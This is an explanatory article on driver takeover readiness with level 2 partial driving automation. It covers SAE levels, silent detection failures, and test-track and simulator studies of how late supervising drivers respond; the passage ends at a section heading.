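# Takeover readiness in level 2 driving: why drivers find it hard to tell what the system cannot detect

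## What a level 2 driver has to do and what the car can show

Level 2, or partial driving automation, covers systems that steer a car and control its speed at the same time while a human driver supervises. Most combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which follows the lane markings. The driver remains responsible for noticing hazards and must be ready to resume steering or braking (a takeover), with or without a prompt from the car.

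The level numbers come from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) breaks driving into subtasks and sorts systems into six levels by who performs each one. Steering and speed control are two of the subtasks. Another group, called "object and event detection and response", covers noticing what is on the road, recognising and classifying it, preparing a response and carrying it out. A level 2 system does only a limited part of this because it cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver has to do the rest. The current edition (2026) describes level 2 more plainly, saying that the car helps with both steering and speed while the driver supervises all the time and steps in whenever necessary.

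| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | Who steps in when the automation cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car, under defined conditions | Car | Driver, after a request or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Car, under defined conditions | Car | Car |
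| 5 | Car, wherever a human could drive | Car | Car |

At level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road, so the car must issue a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control, when it reaches the limits of its design or diagnoses a fault in itself. The request has to come early enough for the driver to respond, and SAE International describes a level 3 system as able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. Level 2 cars also issue takeover requests, but without any such guarantee. The vehicle-safety specialist Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the automation is not obliged to warn the driver supervising it of a problem.

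*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a German simulator test that illustrates how the level 3 guarantee helps a driver. The car drives itself at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the driver works on an unrelated task. It then asks the driver to take over, and at the same moment a row of striped beacons appears across the lane 221 metres ahead, leaving eight seconds before impact. The paper divides the takeover into four steps: perception, awareness, decision and action. The driver perceives the request first, then the road. A level 2 driver facing an unannounced hazard gets no request and has to start from the view through the windscreen.

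A level 3 car cannot issue a takeover request about an obstacle its software never registers, so it has no special ability to report what it has missed. Levels 2 and 3 differ in who has the duty to catch the miss. The label "level 2" doesn't indicate how often a system misses things, because SAE International treats the level as a statement of the manufacturer's design intent, which no test can measure. Two level 2 cars can differ enormously in what they detect while formally requiring the same of their drivers.

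### One obstacle, four outcomes

Cars running Ford's level 2 system, BlueCruise, have crashed into stopped vehicles. When a level 2 car approaches a van stopped in its lane, the car's sensors, usually cameras and often radar, return pixels and echoes. Recognition software groups some of these into a single object and adds it to a running list with a type, a position and a speed. Planning software compares that list with the road ahead and chooses a path and a speed, which control software turns into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. A display may show some of the listed objects, and sometimes the planned path, on a screen or over the driver's view of the road.

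The display is based on the software's record of the road, so it repeats any recognition errors. There are four possible outcomes for the van.

| Outcome | What the car does | Can it trigger a warning? | What a display can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and acted on | Slows behind the van | Yes, though the driver may not need one | The van, and a path that stops short of it |
| Detected but not acted on | Lists the van but keeps going | Yes, if the software registers the conflict | The van, and a path running into it |
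| Not detected | Keeps going | No | The same picture as for an empty lane |
| Wrongly detected | May brake or swerve for something that is not there, or treat the van as something else | Yes, but a false or misleading one | A mark over empty road, or the wrong symbol |

The car sounds a collision warning when an object it has recognized lies in its path and the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed or course) falls below some threshold. If the system has not recognized a van ahead, it has no distance to divide by a closing speed, so it cannot calculate a time to collision. A louder chime or a more cautious threshold therefore helps only with objects the system has already recognized.

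When the car detects the van but fails to act, it can warn the driver in some cases but not others. If avoiding the van takes harder braking than the adaptive cruise control can apply, the software has the information it needs to give a warning. But if the software has mistakenly placed the van in the neighbouring lane, it computes no conflict and gives no warning, just as if it had missed the van altogether. "Silent failure", in which the automation keeps driving wrongly and gives no warning, is therefore a wider term than "undetected hazard". Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, count both errors in which the car's perception software misses a hazard and errors in which the planned path conflicts with one.

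Engineers can partly address the problem. A car can detect fog or a dirty camera and warn the driver that the system is more likely to miss something, but the warning does not identify what it has missed. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it judges a collision imminent and the driver has not responded enough, may detect a van that the level 2 function missed. SAE International leaves emergency braking outside the levels because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. It also notes that the driving automation may share hardware and software with other systems in the car. If emergency braking and the level 2 function depend on the same camera and recognition software, both can miss the same object. A driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to check whether the driver is attending, can prompt someone to look up at the right moment, but only by coincidence,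 because it monitors the driver and does not detect the van.

SAE International defines a "system failure" as a malfunction that keeps the automation from working as designed. In an example from its standard, a faulty camera can no longer find the lane markings, so the car displays a message and switches the function off. The definition excludes temporary lapses that come from a system's inherent design limits. A system may therefore miss a van without a failure in this sense, because every component is working and self-diagnosis has no fault to detect.

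### The judgement that ordinary driving never asks for

Without a warning, a level 2 driver has to see a van standing in the lane, judge whether the car will respond to it, decide to take over, and brake or steer. Drivers of ordinary cars do most of this too, but they don't have to judge what the car will do. An ordinary car does not slow for a van by itself (emergency braking aside), so its driver knows they have to brake or steer. A level 2 driver who sees the same van at the same distance has to predict how the software will respond. The driver could brake for every van, which would be safe enough, but then the automation would have little purpose.

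A level 2 driver supervises the car much as a driving instructor with a second brake pedal supervises a learner, but the instructor's job is easier. The instructor can watch the learner's eyes and feet and ask the learner questions, while the level 2 driver can only observe the car's movements and the display.

Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as having three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A level 2 driver's projection has to include what the car itself will do. Someone can see the van and understand that it is stationary, yet still project the wrong future because they expect the car to stop. According to Wang and colleagues, marks on detected objects mainly help drivers with perception, while a drawing of the planned path helps with projection.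 They also observe that most explanations of what a car is about to do assume that it has perceived the road correctly, which is false when the car has missed something. A driver can check a mark over empty road at a glance, but a missing mark is harder to use because the driver has to see the van first and then work out what the missing mark means.

The prediction rests on a mental model, the driver's working idea of what the system can and cannot do. Koopman argues that in practice drivers get this model from the car's behavior rather than from the manual. If the system stops for the first 20, 50 or 100 red lights, the driver learns that it handles red lights, and bold-face warnings do little to change that belief. If it has trouble where an exit ramp splits off, the driver learns to be ready there. He also criticizes how the limits are written. "Might not detect all traffic lights" doesn't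 tell a driver what to look for, and most people would never work out that a limit applies to horizontal traffic lights but not vertical ones. In his view, a car that never stops for traffic lights is arguably safer than one that stops for nearly all of them, because nobody is confused about what the first will do.

Waiting to see whether the car brakes is riskier than it feels, because it leaves an unsure driver little time to act. Suppose the car normally slows for stationary traffic at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. From 100 km/h it needs about 129 metres to stop, so it should start braking 4.6 seconds away from the van. A driver braking as hard as a dry road allows, at roughly 8 metres per second squared, needs 48 metres, or 1.7 seconds at the initial speed. The driver therefore has 2.9 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and start braking hard enough to stop in time.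 Getting a foot to the pedal and the brakes fully on might take one second, which leaves less than two to notice the problem and be sure of it. If the car usually brakes later and harder, at 5 metres per second squared, the driver has only about one second in total, and applying the brakes might take all of it. Steering round the van may take less road than stopping, provided that the next lane is free.

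These figures also assume that the driver knows when the car should start braking and is watching for it. Koopman says that people take a fraction of a second, at best, to start responding to a visible problem, and that they can take tens of seconds when the situation needs thought. They take longer when they are not expecting to intervene.

The standard's own example of supervising gives the driver much more time. A driver notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead in a curve, and brakes. The driver can wait until the error is visible because both vehicles are moving. At 100 km/h, a 50-metre gap to a car doing 90 takes 18 seconds to close, while the same gap to a stationary van takes 1.8 seconds. SAE International tells drivers not to wait for an alert. With a stationary obstacle, they often don't have time to wait for visible misbehaviour either,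 and must act on a prediction of what the system will do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general form of this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The remaining work, watching for rare failures and stepping in when one occurs, tends to be the hard part. Automation also takes away the regular practice and involvement that would have made people good at stepping in.

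In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) apply the argument to level 2 and regard the driver's duties as a textbook case of leftover tasks. They compare the driver to someone whose teammate has the instructions for an assignment. That person knows only that the teammate may become unable to continue at some point, without notice, and that they will then have to finish the job immediately and take the blame for any failure. Canellas and Haga cite research going back to the 1950s which found that people cannot keep up monitoring for long periods. They also doubt that a driver can tell when to switch the system off, because so much of its working is hidden. SAE International's reply is in effect already in the standard, which describes itself as a classification and imposes no design requirements. That reply is fair but limited, because it also means that the levels assign the driver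 a job without anyone having shown that a person can do it.

Koopman points out that drivers supervise automation less well as it becomes more reliable. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will keep a foot near the brake. After the car has stopped correctly 999 times in a row, hardly anyone will be ready to brake when it fails to stop at the thousandth sign.

The example is hypothetical. If the driver of the bad car catches 99 of every 100 errors, the driver and car together still run one stop sign in 200. If the driver of the good car catches none, they run one in 1,000. The irony therefore shows that drivers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as automation improves, and that a manufacturer cannot count on drivers to supervise a good system as well as they supervise a poor one. It does not show that improving the automation makes driving more dangerous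 overall. Only data from real roads can settle whether either pair does better than an attentive driver with no automation.

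## Volvo's test-track experiments: drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested real drivers in a situation similar to Koopman's hypothetical one, in which a car stops correctly 999 times and then fails. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. In the two experiments that provided the crash figures, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

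Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of these 76 drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each driver sat in a Volvo XC90 that followed another XC90, driven by a robot, at up to 70 km/h on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg with no other traffic. The researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person stands in for the machine. A safety driver sat in the back seat beside a test leader, who asked for ratings during the drive and watched the participant's eyes on a video feed.

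Sixteen drivers read written instructions, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise continuously, that they could steer or brake at any time, and that the system had limits. The examples of situations that needed a driver included potholes and objects in the lane, so the drivers had heard about the hazard they would meet.

When a driver looked away for too long or too often, the test leader triggered a reminder on the instrument panel, such as "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road". If the driver ignored it, a stronger one followed, for instance with a sound or a red icon. Half of the 60 classroom-trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go, they got a visual message after five seconds and a sound after ten. All the other drivers could take their hands off. According to Victor and colleagues, the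 reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel as intended.

The object first came into view about 11 seconds (206 metres) ahead, as the test car went through a curve and over a crest. With about eight seconds left, the road straightened and the lead car hid the object again. The lead car began to swerve out of the lane at 3.5 seconds, and the object was in full view at 2.5 seconds. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

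| Drivers who crashed | Stationary car | Garbage bag | Both objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| All drivers | 8 of 30 (27%) | 13 of 46 (28%) | 21 of 76 (28%) |

The stationary car was an inflatable dummy. Drivers hit it about as often as they hit the garbage bag, so it is harder to explain the crashes as drivers deciding that a bag was not worth avoiding. With 76 drivers, the overall crash rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 39%), and the later papers round it up to a third.

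### From noticing to steering

Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to time each driver's first sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel, start of steering and start of braking. The 21 drivers who crashed were later to show surprise, touch the wheel and steer than the 55 who avoided the object. Of the 21, seven never touched the wheel, ten never steered and none braked. All 55 who avoided the object steered, and six of them also braked.

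All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds, so inattention in the last moments does not explain the crashes. Most drivers also noticed that something was wrong. Among the classroom-trained drivers, the median surprise reaction came about 7.5 seconds before the object, but the median driver started steering only about 1.5 seconds before it. For part of those six seconds, the lead car blocked the view and there was nothing to steer around yet. Drivers who had glimpsed something standing in the lane could still have slowed down before seeing it again, but hardly anyone did.

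After the event, the drivers rated on a seven-point scale how far they had trusted the automation to handle it. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust or the four in the middle crashed. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at almost the same moment (medians of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before the object), but low-trust drivers acted earlier. They started steering 1.9 seconds before the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. Among those whose hands were off the wheel, low-trust drivers took hold of it 2.4 seconds before the object and high-trust drivers 1.2 seconds before.

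Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are weakened by their timing, since drivers gave them after learning whether they had crashed. Some of the 21 may have said they trusted the car because it was a comfortable explanation for hitting something. The same caution applies to an earlier analysis of the drivers' own accounts, in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. The long delay between surprise and steering does not depend on the ratings, because the researchers measured it from the videos.

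### Expectation mismatch

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the car to respond and it does not. As with Koopman's red lights, the expectation comes from what the driver has seen the car do. A briefing warned the driver about objects in the lane, but the driver has watched the car keep its distance and hold its lane for half an hour. When the object appears, the driver sees it and understands that it is standing still, but wrongly projects that the car will brake or steer around it, and so sees no reason to act.

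Until the moment when braking should begin, a car that is about to brake feels exactly the same from the driver's seat as one that has failed to detect the object, so a driver who wrongly expects the car to brake finds out very late. At 100 km/h, a driver who expects the car to brake late and fairly hard has about one second to step in when it doesn't. At the track's 70 km/h, the same calculation gives 0.7 seconds, which is too little for most people to notice that the car isn't slowing and get the brakes fully on. By then swerving was the better option, and the drivers who avoided the obstacle did so by swerving.

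Drivers who see the car handle some situations well can also come to expect it to handle others that it can't. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Itoh, drivers who had repeatedly watched adaptive cruise control slow down behind a stopping car came to expect it to brake for a car that had already stopped, which was beyond its limits. The two situations look much alike to a driver, but the software may treat them quite differently, and a driver can't learn this from half an hour of smooth car-following.

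Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory from neuroscience called predictive processing, which Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018) apply to driving in *Great expectations*. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and responds mainly to the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the input. The predictions come from a learned "generative model" of how events in the world produce sights, sounds and other sensations. A person can remove a prediction error by revising the prediction or by acting so that the input comes to match it.

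In their basic example, a driver follows another car on an empty highway and predicts that it will stay the same size in their view. If the lead car slows down, its image expands, an effect called looming, and this is a prediction error. The driver can accept that the gap is closing or brake until the expansion stops.

Looming, the growth of an object's image as a driver approaches it, is a weak signal at first. The angle the object fills in the driver's view grows at roughly *wv*/*d*², where *w* is the object's width, *v* is the driver's speed and *d* is the distance, so halving the distance makes the image expand four times as fast. At 70 km/h, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide expands by about 0.6 degrees per second at 60 metres and 2.2 degrees per second at 30 metres. Someone driving manually has no reason to tolerate this expansion, since nobody else is going to brake. A driver who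 expects the automation to brake late has already predicted some expansion, and so lets the image grow further before counting it as an error. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed silently while the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using plain cruise control, which only holds a speed.

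The theory has more trouble explaining the differences among the trusting drivers, since 25 of the 46 avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still tracking the lead car from moment to moment, while the ones who crashed were following the drive only in general terms and so had no precise prediction for the looming object to violate. They also consider that some people may build up evidence more slowly. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and because the theory can fit both the drivers who steered and those who didn't, it explains little about who will steer. Engström and colleagues describe their paper as a first attempt to bring these ideas into applied driving research. The simpler claim that people hold back when they think the car is about to brake doesn't depend on the neuroscience.

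The theory implies that a prompt should help, because it would start the driver predicting earlier. Alongside the Volvo data, *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a second test-track experiment in which drivers did not have to supervise the automation. It issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took over, none crashed, and they drove about as well as they did after driving manually. This suggests that drivers have the skill to handle such events once they know they must act. However, the two experiments differed in more than the prompt, and a level 2 car cannot prompt the driver about an object it hasn't detected.

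### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

Carmakers can check on a supervising driver by sensing hands on the wheel or by watching the eyes. Pipkorn and colleagues tested the first method by comparing the 30 classroom-trained drivers who had to hold the wheel with the 30 who did not. The hands-on group started steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the object and the hands-off group 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Holding the wheel removes the time needed to reach for it, but most of the delay in this experiment came from drivers waiting for the car to act.

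The crash counts also show no benefit from keeping hands on the wheel, with 30% of drivers crashing with hands on and 26% with hands off, but the groups are small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points fewer crashes with hands on to 25 points more, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Pipkorn and colleagues limit their conclusion to stationary objects ahead. They think that hands on the wheel may help when the fault is in the steering, since a driver may resist a sudden wrong turn by reflex. They cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers coped better with an unannounced drift out of the lane when the car required those who ignored its visual reminders to put their hands on the wheel.

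Drivers' gaze is a better guide to who will crash, although it reveals less in the final seconds than over the whole drive. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which of 54 of the drivers would crash from their behaviour before the event. Three habits were associated with a higher risk: looking at the road ahead too little, responding slowly to attention reminders, and keeping the gaze fixed on the centre of the road. Looking too little was the most common and applied to 70% of those who crashed. A driver monitoring camera that only measures time spent looking away would rate a driver with a fixed gaze as attentive. Since the researchers derived these patterns from drivers whose outcomes they already knew, the patterns still need to be tested on new drivers.

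### How far the 28% applies outside the track

Each driver faced only one surprise event, because anyone who has been through one will expect another. The 28% is therefore the share of drivers who failed at one particular event, and is weak evidence of how often a given driver would fail on the road. The event was also hard, with 2.5 seconds of clear view. No group faced it while driving manually, so some of the 21 might have crashed even without automation.

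The participants knew they were in a study, on an empty track, with two staff members in the car. Some may have assumed nobody would let them come to harm. Pipkorn and colleagues concede that the experiments lacked realism and note that making them more realistic would be hard to do ethically.

The automation was also unusual, and it is hard to say in which direction this biased the result. Cars on sale make small mistakes, such as wandering in the lane, which participants never saw in their half-hour session. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that less precise steering would lower trust and keep drivers more involved. But owners can drive a car for months before it misses something, so they have far longer to build up trust.

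In a 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers also responded to hazards later with level 2 automation than when driving manually. The test-track scenario is realistic, since a car ahead changed lanes in much the same way before a Ford running BlueCruise hit a stopped car in San Antonio.

### Telling drivers about the limits

Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for trust low enough that drivers step in but high enough that they don't switch the system off. The simplest way to lower trust is to tell people what the system can't do. Volvo's drivers had been told, but at least 12 of the 60 with classroom training still crashed. The experiment can't show whether the instructions helped a little, because every driver received some.

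Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied what drivers were told about a car independently of what it could do. Their team at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, working for the US road-safety regulator, modified an Infiniti Q50 to run two versions of its steering automation. The better version kept to the centre of the lane and managed most curves, while the worse one drifted from side to side and could not take curves without help. The 96 participants received one of two training packages, each consisting of a video presentation and a talk at the car like one a dealer might give. Drivers given one package heard that they would "likely need to intervene" and that curves might cause trouble. Those given the other heard that they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances". The two versions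 and two packages made four groups of 24, and two of those groups received training that was wrong about the car.

Everyone first drove 36 miles on public roads, which took about 45 minutes. They then drove 12 stretches of a closed track at 40 mph, sometimes texting or watching a video and sometimes doing neither. The seventh stretch included a surprise event with no alert. For half of the drivers, the safety driver in the back secretly steered the car over the right-hand lane marking. For the other half, the car directly ahead swerved away and revealed another that had braked hard from 40 to 20 mph.

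Neither training nor steering quality significantly affected how long the surprise lasted. But drivers given the optimistic training, which said the system rarely needed help, had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to about 9. On the track, among drivers with the better steering, those given the optimistic training also looked away from the road more than those given the cautious training, by about six percentage points.

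The lack of an effect on response times is weaker evidence about warnings than it seems. Both packages varied only what drivers heard about steering, so the study didn't test whether a warning about obstacles prepares drivers for one. The timing measure was also crude. Russell and colleagues timed each event from its start until it was resolved, and when a slow car appeared ahead, the adaptive cruise control could resolve it without the driver. Several drivers watched the road and let it do so without braking, and said afterwards that they had wanted to "see what the car would do". The drivers in Gothenburg who crashed seem to have waited in the same way. In Virginia, though, the slow car was still moving and the cruise control could handle it, which gave the drivers who waited another reason to wait next time.

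Experiencing a surprise had clearer effects than hearing about the system. Afterward, drivers in all four groups looked away less, by about three percentage points overall and eight during the video task, and their odds of having their hands off the wheel fell by half. Their stated trust in the steering did not drop significantly, and it rose by about one point on a seven-point scale between the start and end of the study, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in how they drove. The study does not show how long that change lasts, because Russell and colleagues followed it only for the remaining five stretches of track and had promised the drivers that no more surprises were planned.

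If a bad experience teaches drivers more than a briefing, training could supply that experience safely. Ebadi (2020) tried this in *Improving Drivers’ Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Ebadi turned to training after an experiment with better dashboards, because no dashboard can show a hazard the car has not detected. In the training, which ran on an ordinary computer, drivers made a safety mistake in a scenario, received feedback and an explanation of how to avoid it, and practised until they got it right. A second group read a user manual and a third received placebo training. All three groups then drove a high-fidelity simulator through situations that the level 2 system could not handle.

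Drivers who had practised took back control more successfully than either of the other groups and had better situation awareness. The most important result is that the manual worked less well than making the mistakes on a screen, since owners are supposed to learn about these limits from a manual. But Ebadi's training covered takeovers prompted by the car as well as hazards it misses, so the benefit isn't specific to undetected hazards. The test drives also took each person through several scenarios, and a driver who has already had to take over once is watching for the next time. In Volvo's experiments, the automation needed no help for half an hour before the lead car pulled away, so drivers had no earlier takeover to alert them. It is not known whether this kind of practice would still work after half an hour, or a year, without incident.

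## Simulator studies of how supervising drivers notice and respond

Unlike Volvo's test-track experiments, a simulator study can put the same driver through many hazards, with and without automation, and record separately when the driver looks at each hazard and when they respond with their hands or feet. Researchers can then tell whether supervising drivers see the danger late or see it in time but act late.

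### Looking in time, acting late

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, researchers at the University of Leeds and Jaguar Land Rover had 48 regular drivers make four drives of about nine minutes each through a simulated town at 30 mph. Each person drove manually and with hands-off level 2 automation, both by day and after dark. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard, so the drivers did not have to guess which ones it could detect. They could take over by braking, turning the wheel or pressing a button.

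About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road from the left or right, or an oncoming car signalled that it would turn across the driver's path. In half of these events, the pedestrian stepped into the road or the car turned, with two to four seconds to impact. In the other half, the pedestrian stopped half a metre short of the road or the car waited. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers first looked at the pedestrian or car, and the simulator recorded when they first braked or steered.

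| Hazard | First response when driving manually | First response with level 2 | Delay with level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from the left | 0.58 s before stepping out | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian steps out from the right | 0.02 s after stepping out | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turns across | 1.64 s before turning | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Drivers looked at these three hazards about equally early with and without automation, but responded 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later with it. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in one second. In five of the six events, automation made no measurable difference to how early drivers looked. In the other, drivers using level 2 looked about half a second earlier at the pedestrian who approached from the left and stopped. The researchers suspect that this result is a fluke, because at that moment the pedestrian who would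 stop was indistinguishable from the one who would step out.

Darkness made drivers in this experiment slower to look, whereas automation had made them slower to respond. In the dark, they took about 2.2 seconds to look at the left-hand pedestrian who stopped, compared with 1.5 seconds by day, but darkness did not measurably delay their first response to any hazard that became real.

According to the study's fitted model, a typical manual driver after dark had about a 23% chance of braking or steering for the left-hand pedestrian who stopped, and a 42% chance for the right-hand one. With level 2, the chances were about 6% and 5%. This suggests that drivers in control of the car often acted on the possibility that someone might step out, while supervising drivers mostly waited until someone did. Waiting is not a mistake when the pedestrian stops, but it leaves less room to respond when the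 pedestrian keeps walking.

The paper's explanation is based on how people steer. Manual drivers look back and forth between the road far ahead and the road just in front of the car, and constantly adjust their steering to what they see. Psychologists call this link between seeing and moving perceptual-motor coupling. When the car does the steering, drivers can look at all the same things, but they are not already steering by what they see. To respond to a hazard, they have to start steering from scratch, so they can look on time and still steer late.

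The researchers also suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond, as in Volvo's experiments, even though they knew that this car could not. Another explanation they offer is that drivers had to bring their hands back to the wheel. fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a German research report on hands-free driving, puts that movement at about 0.3 seconds, which is at most half of the delay. Drivers who braked did not need their hands.

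The instructions may also have contributed to the delay. The researchers asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible and to switch it back on promptly after a takeover, which gave them a reason to put off intervening. Owners who enjoy the system have a similar reason, so the delay may still be realistic. The study also counted any turn of the wheel beyond two degrees as a response, and manual drivers may turn it that far just to stay in lane. Such corrections can't have been very common, because most manual drivers after dark showed no response to the pedestrians who stopped.

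A nine-minute drive with a hazard every minute is a poor test of vigilance. The paper cites a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024), in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall, they did about as well with level 2 as when driving manually, but their performance declined more over the session with level 2. The finding that automation does not impair drivers' visual attention may therefore hold only for short, eventful drives.

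### Attention to the surroundings

An eye tracker shows where drivers look, but not how much attention they give to what is there. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, tried to measure attention with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Thirty people drove a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a test track near Stuttgart for about 17 minutes in each of three conditions: manually, as supervisors of a level 2 system and as users of a level 3 system. The researchers gave drivers a different job in the two automated conditions, but the automation drove the same way in both, apart from one planned error at level 2.

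In one simulator study, drivers wore headphones that played a stream of beeps they could ignore, with an occasional unexpected sound such as laughter or a helicopter. About a third of a second after an unexpected sound, the brain produces a voltage peak called the P3a, which researchers use to gauge how much attention the sound has drawn. The average peak was 1.44 microvolts in manual driving, 1.05 at level 2 and 0.92 at level 3, but drivers rated level 2 as just as demanding as manual driving and only level 3 as easier.

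Figalová and colleagues had predicted no difference between manual driving and level 2, and the one they found was only just statistically significant. Earlier simulator studies had found a smaller P3a in manual driving than in automated driving. The researchers leave open whether supervising uses up attention or whether drivers tune out sounds that matter less when they aren't steering. A driver concentrating hard on the road could also respond weakly to a helicopter sound in the headphones.

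The planned error is easier to interpret. About seven minutes into the level 2 drive, the safety driver made the car drift slowly to the right on a straight stretch. Six of the 30 drivers did not notice it, although their only job was to watch for failures. The drift was gentle and there was nothing to hit, so they might have noticed a more dangerous one.

### How drivers use the time they have

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how drivers' responses change with the severity of a failure. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, sat in a simulator with their hands resting on the wheel while the car drove itself round a bend at 18 mph. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turning without warning, so the car began to drift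 towards the edge of the road. The driver had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take control and then steer back.

The researchers described each failure by its time to lane crossing, the seconds until the car would reach the edge of the lane if nobody steered. This ranged from 2.2 seconds for the most severe failure to nearly 20 for the mildest. Drivers went through 192 trials, with 28 kinds of failure mixed together so that they couldn't learn a single response. In half of the trials they also did a mentally demanding task that left their eyes free, pressing a button when they heard certain letters and keeping a count of each in memory.

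On average, the time left when the driver took over followed a straight line:

time to lane crossing at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at failure (in seconds)

With 2.0 seconds available, the average driver reacts in 0.95 seconds and takes over with 1.05 seconds left. With 4.7 seconds available, the driver takes about 2.7 seconds to react and has about 2.0 left. Each extra second of warning time therefore adds only 0.36 seconds to the safety margin, because the driver takes 0.64 seconds longer to respond.

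Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the evidence of an error over time, so that a small error visible for a long time prompts the same response as a large error visible briefly. If so, an extra second before the car reaches the edge adds only part of a second to the driver's margin. It would add the full second if drivers had a fixed reaction time, and nothing if they waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge. On this account, reaction times measured in sudden, severe failures will be too short for gradual ones, and a designer who gives drivers twice as much time can't expect twice the margin.

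The memory task cut the margin by about 0.10 seconds, regardless of severity. It also made responses roughly 10% more variable and the first turn of the wheel about 12% smaller for the same time left. These changes are small, and on average a driver who is thinking about something else still takes over in time, but they have a much larger effect on the worst responses.

### The same driver, early and late

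The formula gives an average, but actual responses varied widely. In the fitted model, 61% of the variation came from the same driver responding differently on different occasions, and 35% from differences between drivers. The rest was statistical uncertainty.

A typical driver who repeatedly faces the failure that allows 4.7 seconds will usually take over with 1.3 to 2.7 seconds left, based on the model's estimate of how much one person varies. Much of the risk comes from ordinary drivers on a bad occasion, so a manufacturer that finds the slow drivers and gives them more training or earlier warnings would reduce the risk less than if most of the variation were between drivers. One good takeover is also weak evidence that the same driver's next one will be good. The participants were all young adults, so differences between people probably matter more among drivers in general.

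Mole and colleagues used the model to simulate large numbers of drivers and estimate how often such variation would be dangerous. They counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained, since by then the driver might not be able to keep the car in its lane.

| Time available at failure | Unsafe outcomes without the memory task | Unsafe outcomes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.3% | 4.4% |
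| More than 4 seconds | about 0.5% | about 1.5% |

The memory task delays responses by a tenth of a second on average but roughly triples the rate of unsafe outcomes. Responses become slightly later overall and more variable, so many more of the slowest ones exceed the limit.

Failures that give drivers about two seconds to respond are plausible on real roads. A car that stops turning and goes straight on at 60 mph in a bend with a 500-metre radius reaches the edge of its lane in 1.6 seconds. In a gentler motorway bend at 70 mph, it takes 2.7 seconds. Mole and colleagues also considered the effect of surprise. In a review of earlier experiments, drivers facing their first takeover were about one second slower than those who had experienced one before. When that second is added to the model's reaction times, the car leaves its lane in more than 75% of failures on these two bends. This figure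 is only a rough illustration of how little spare time there is, because the extra second comes from takeovers that the car requested and 1.6 seconds is shorter than any failure the drivers faced.

### Why a drifting car is a favourable case

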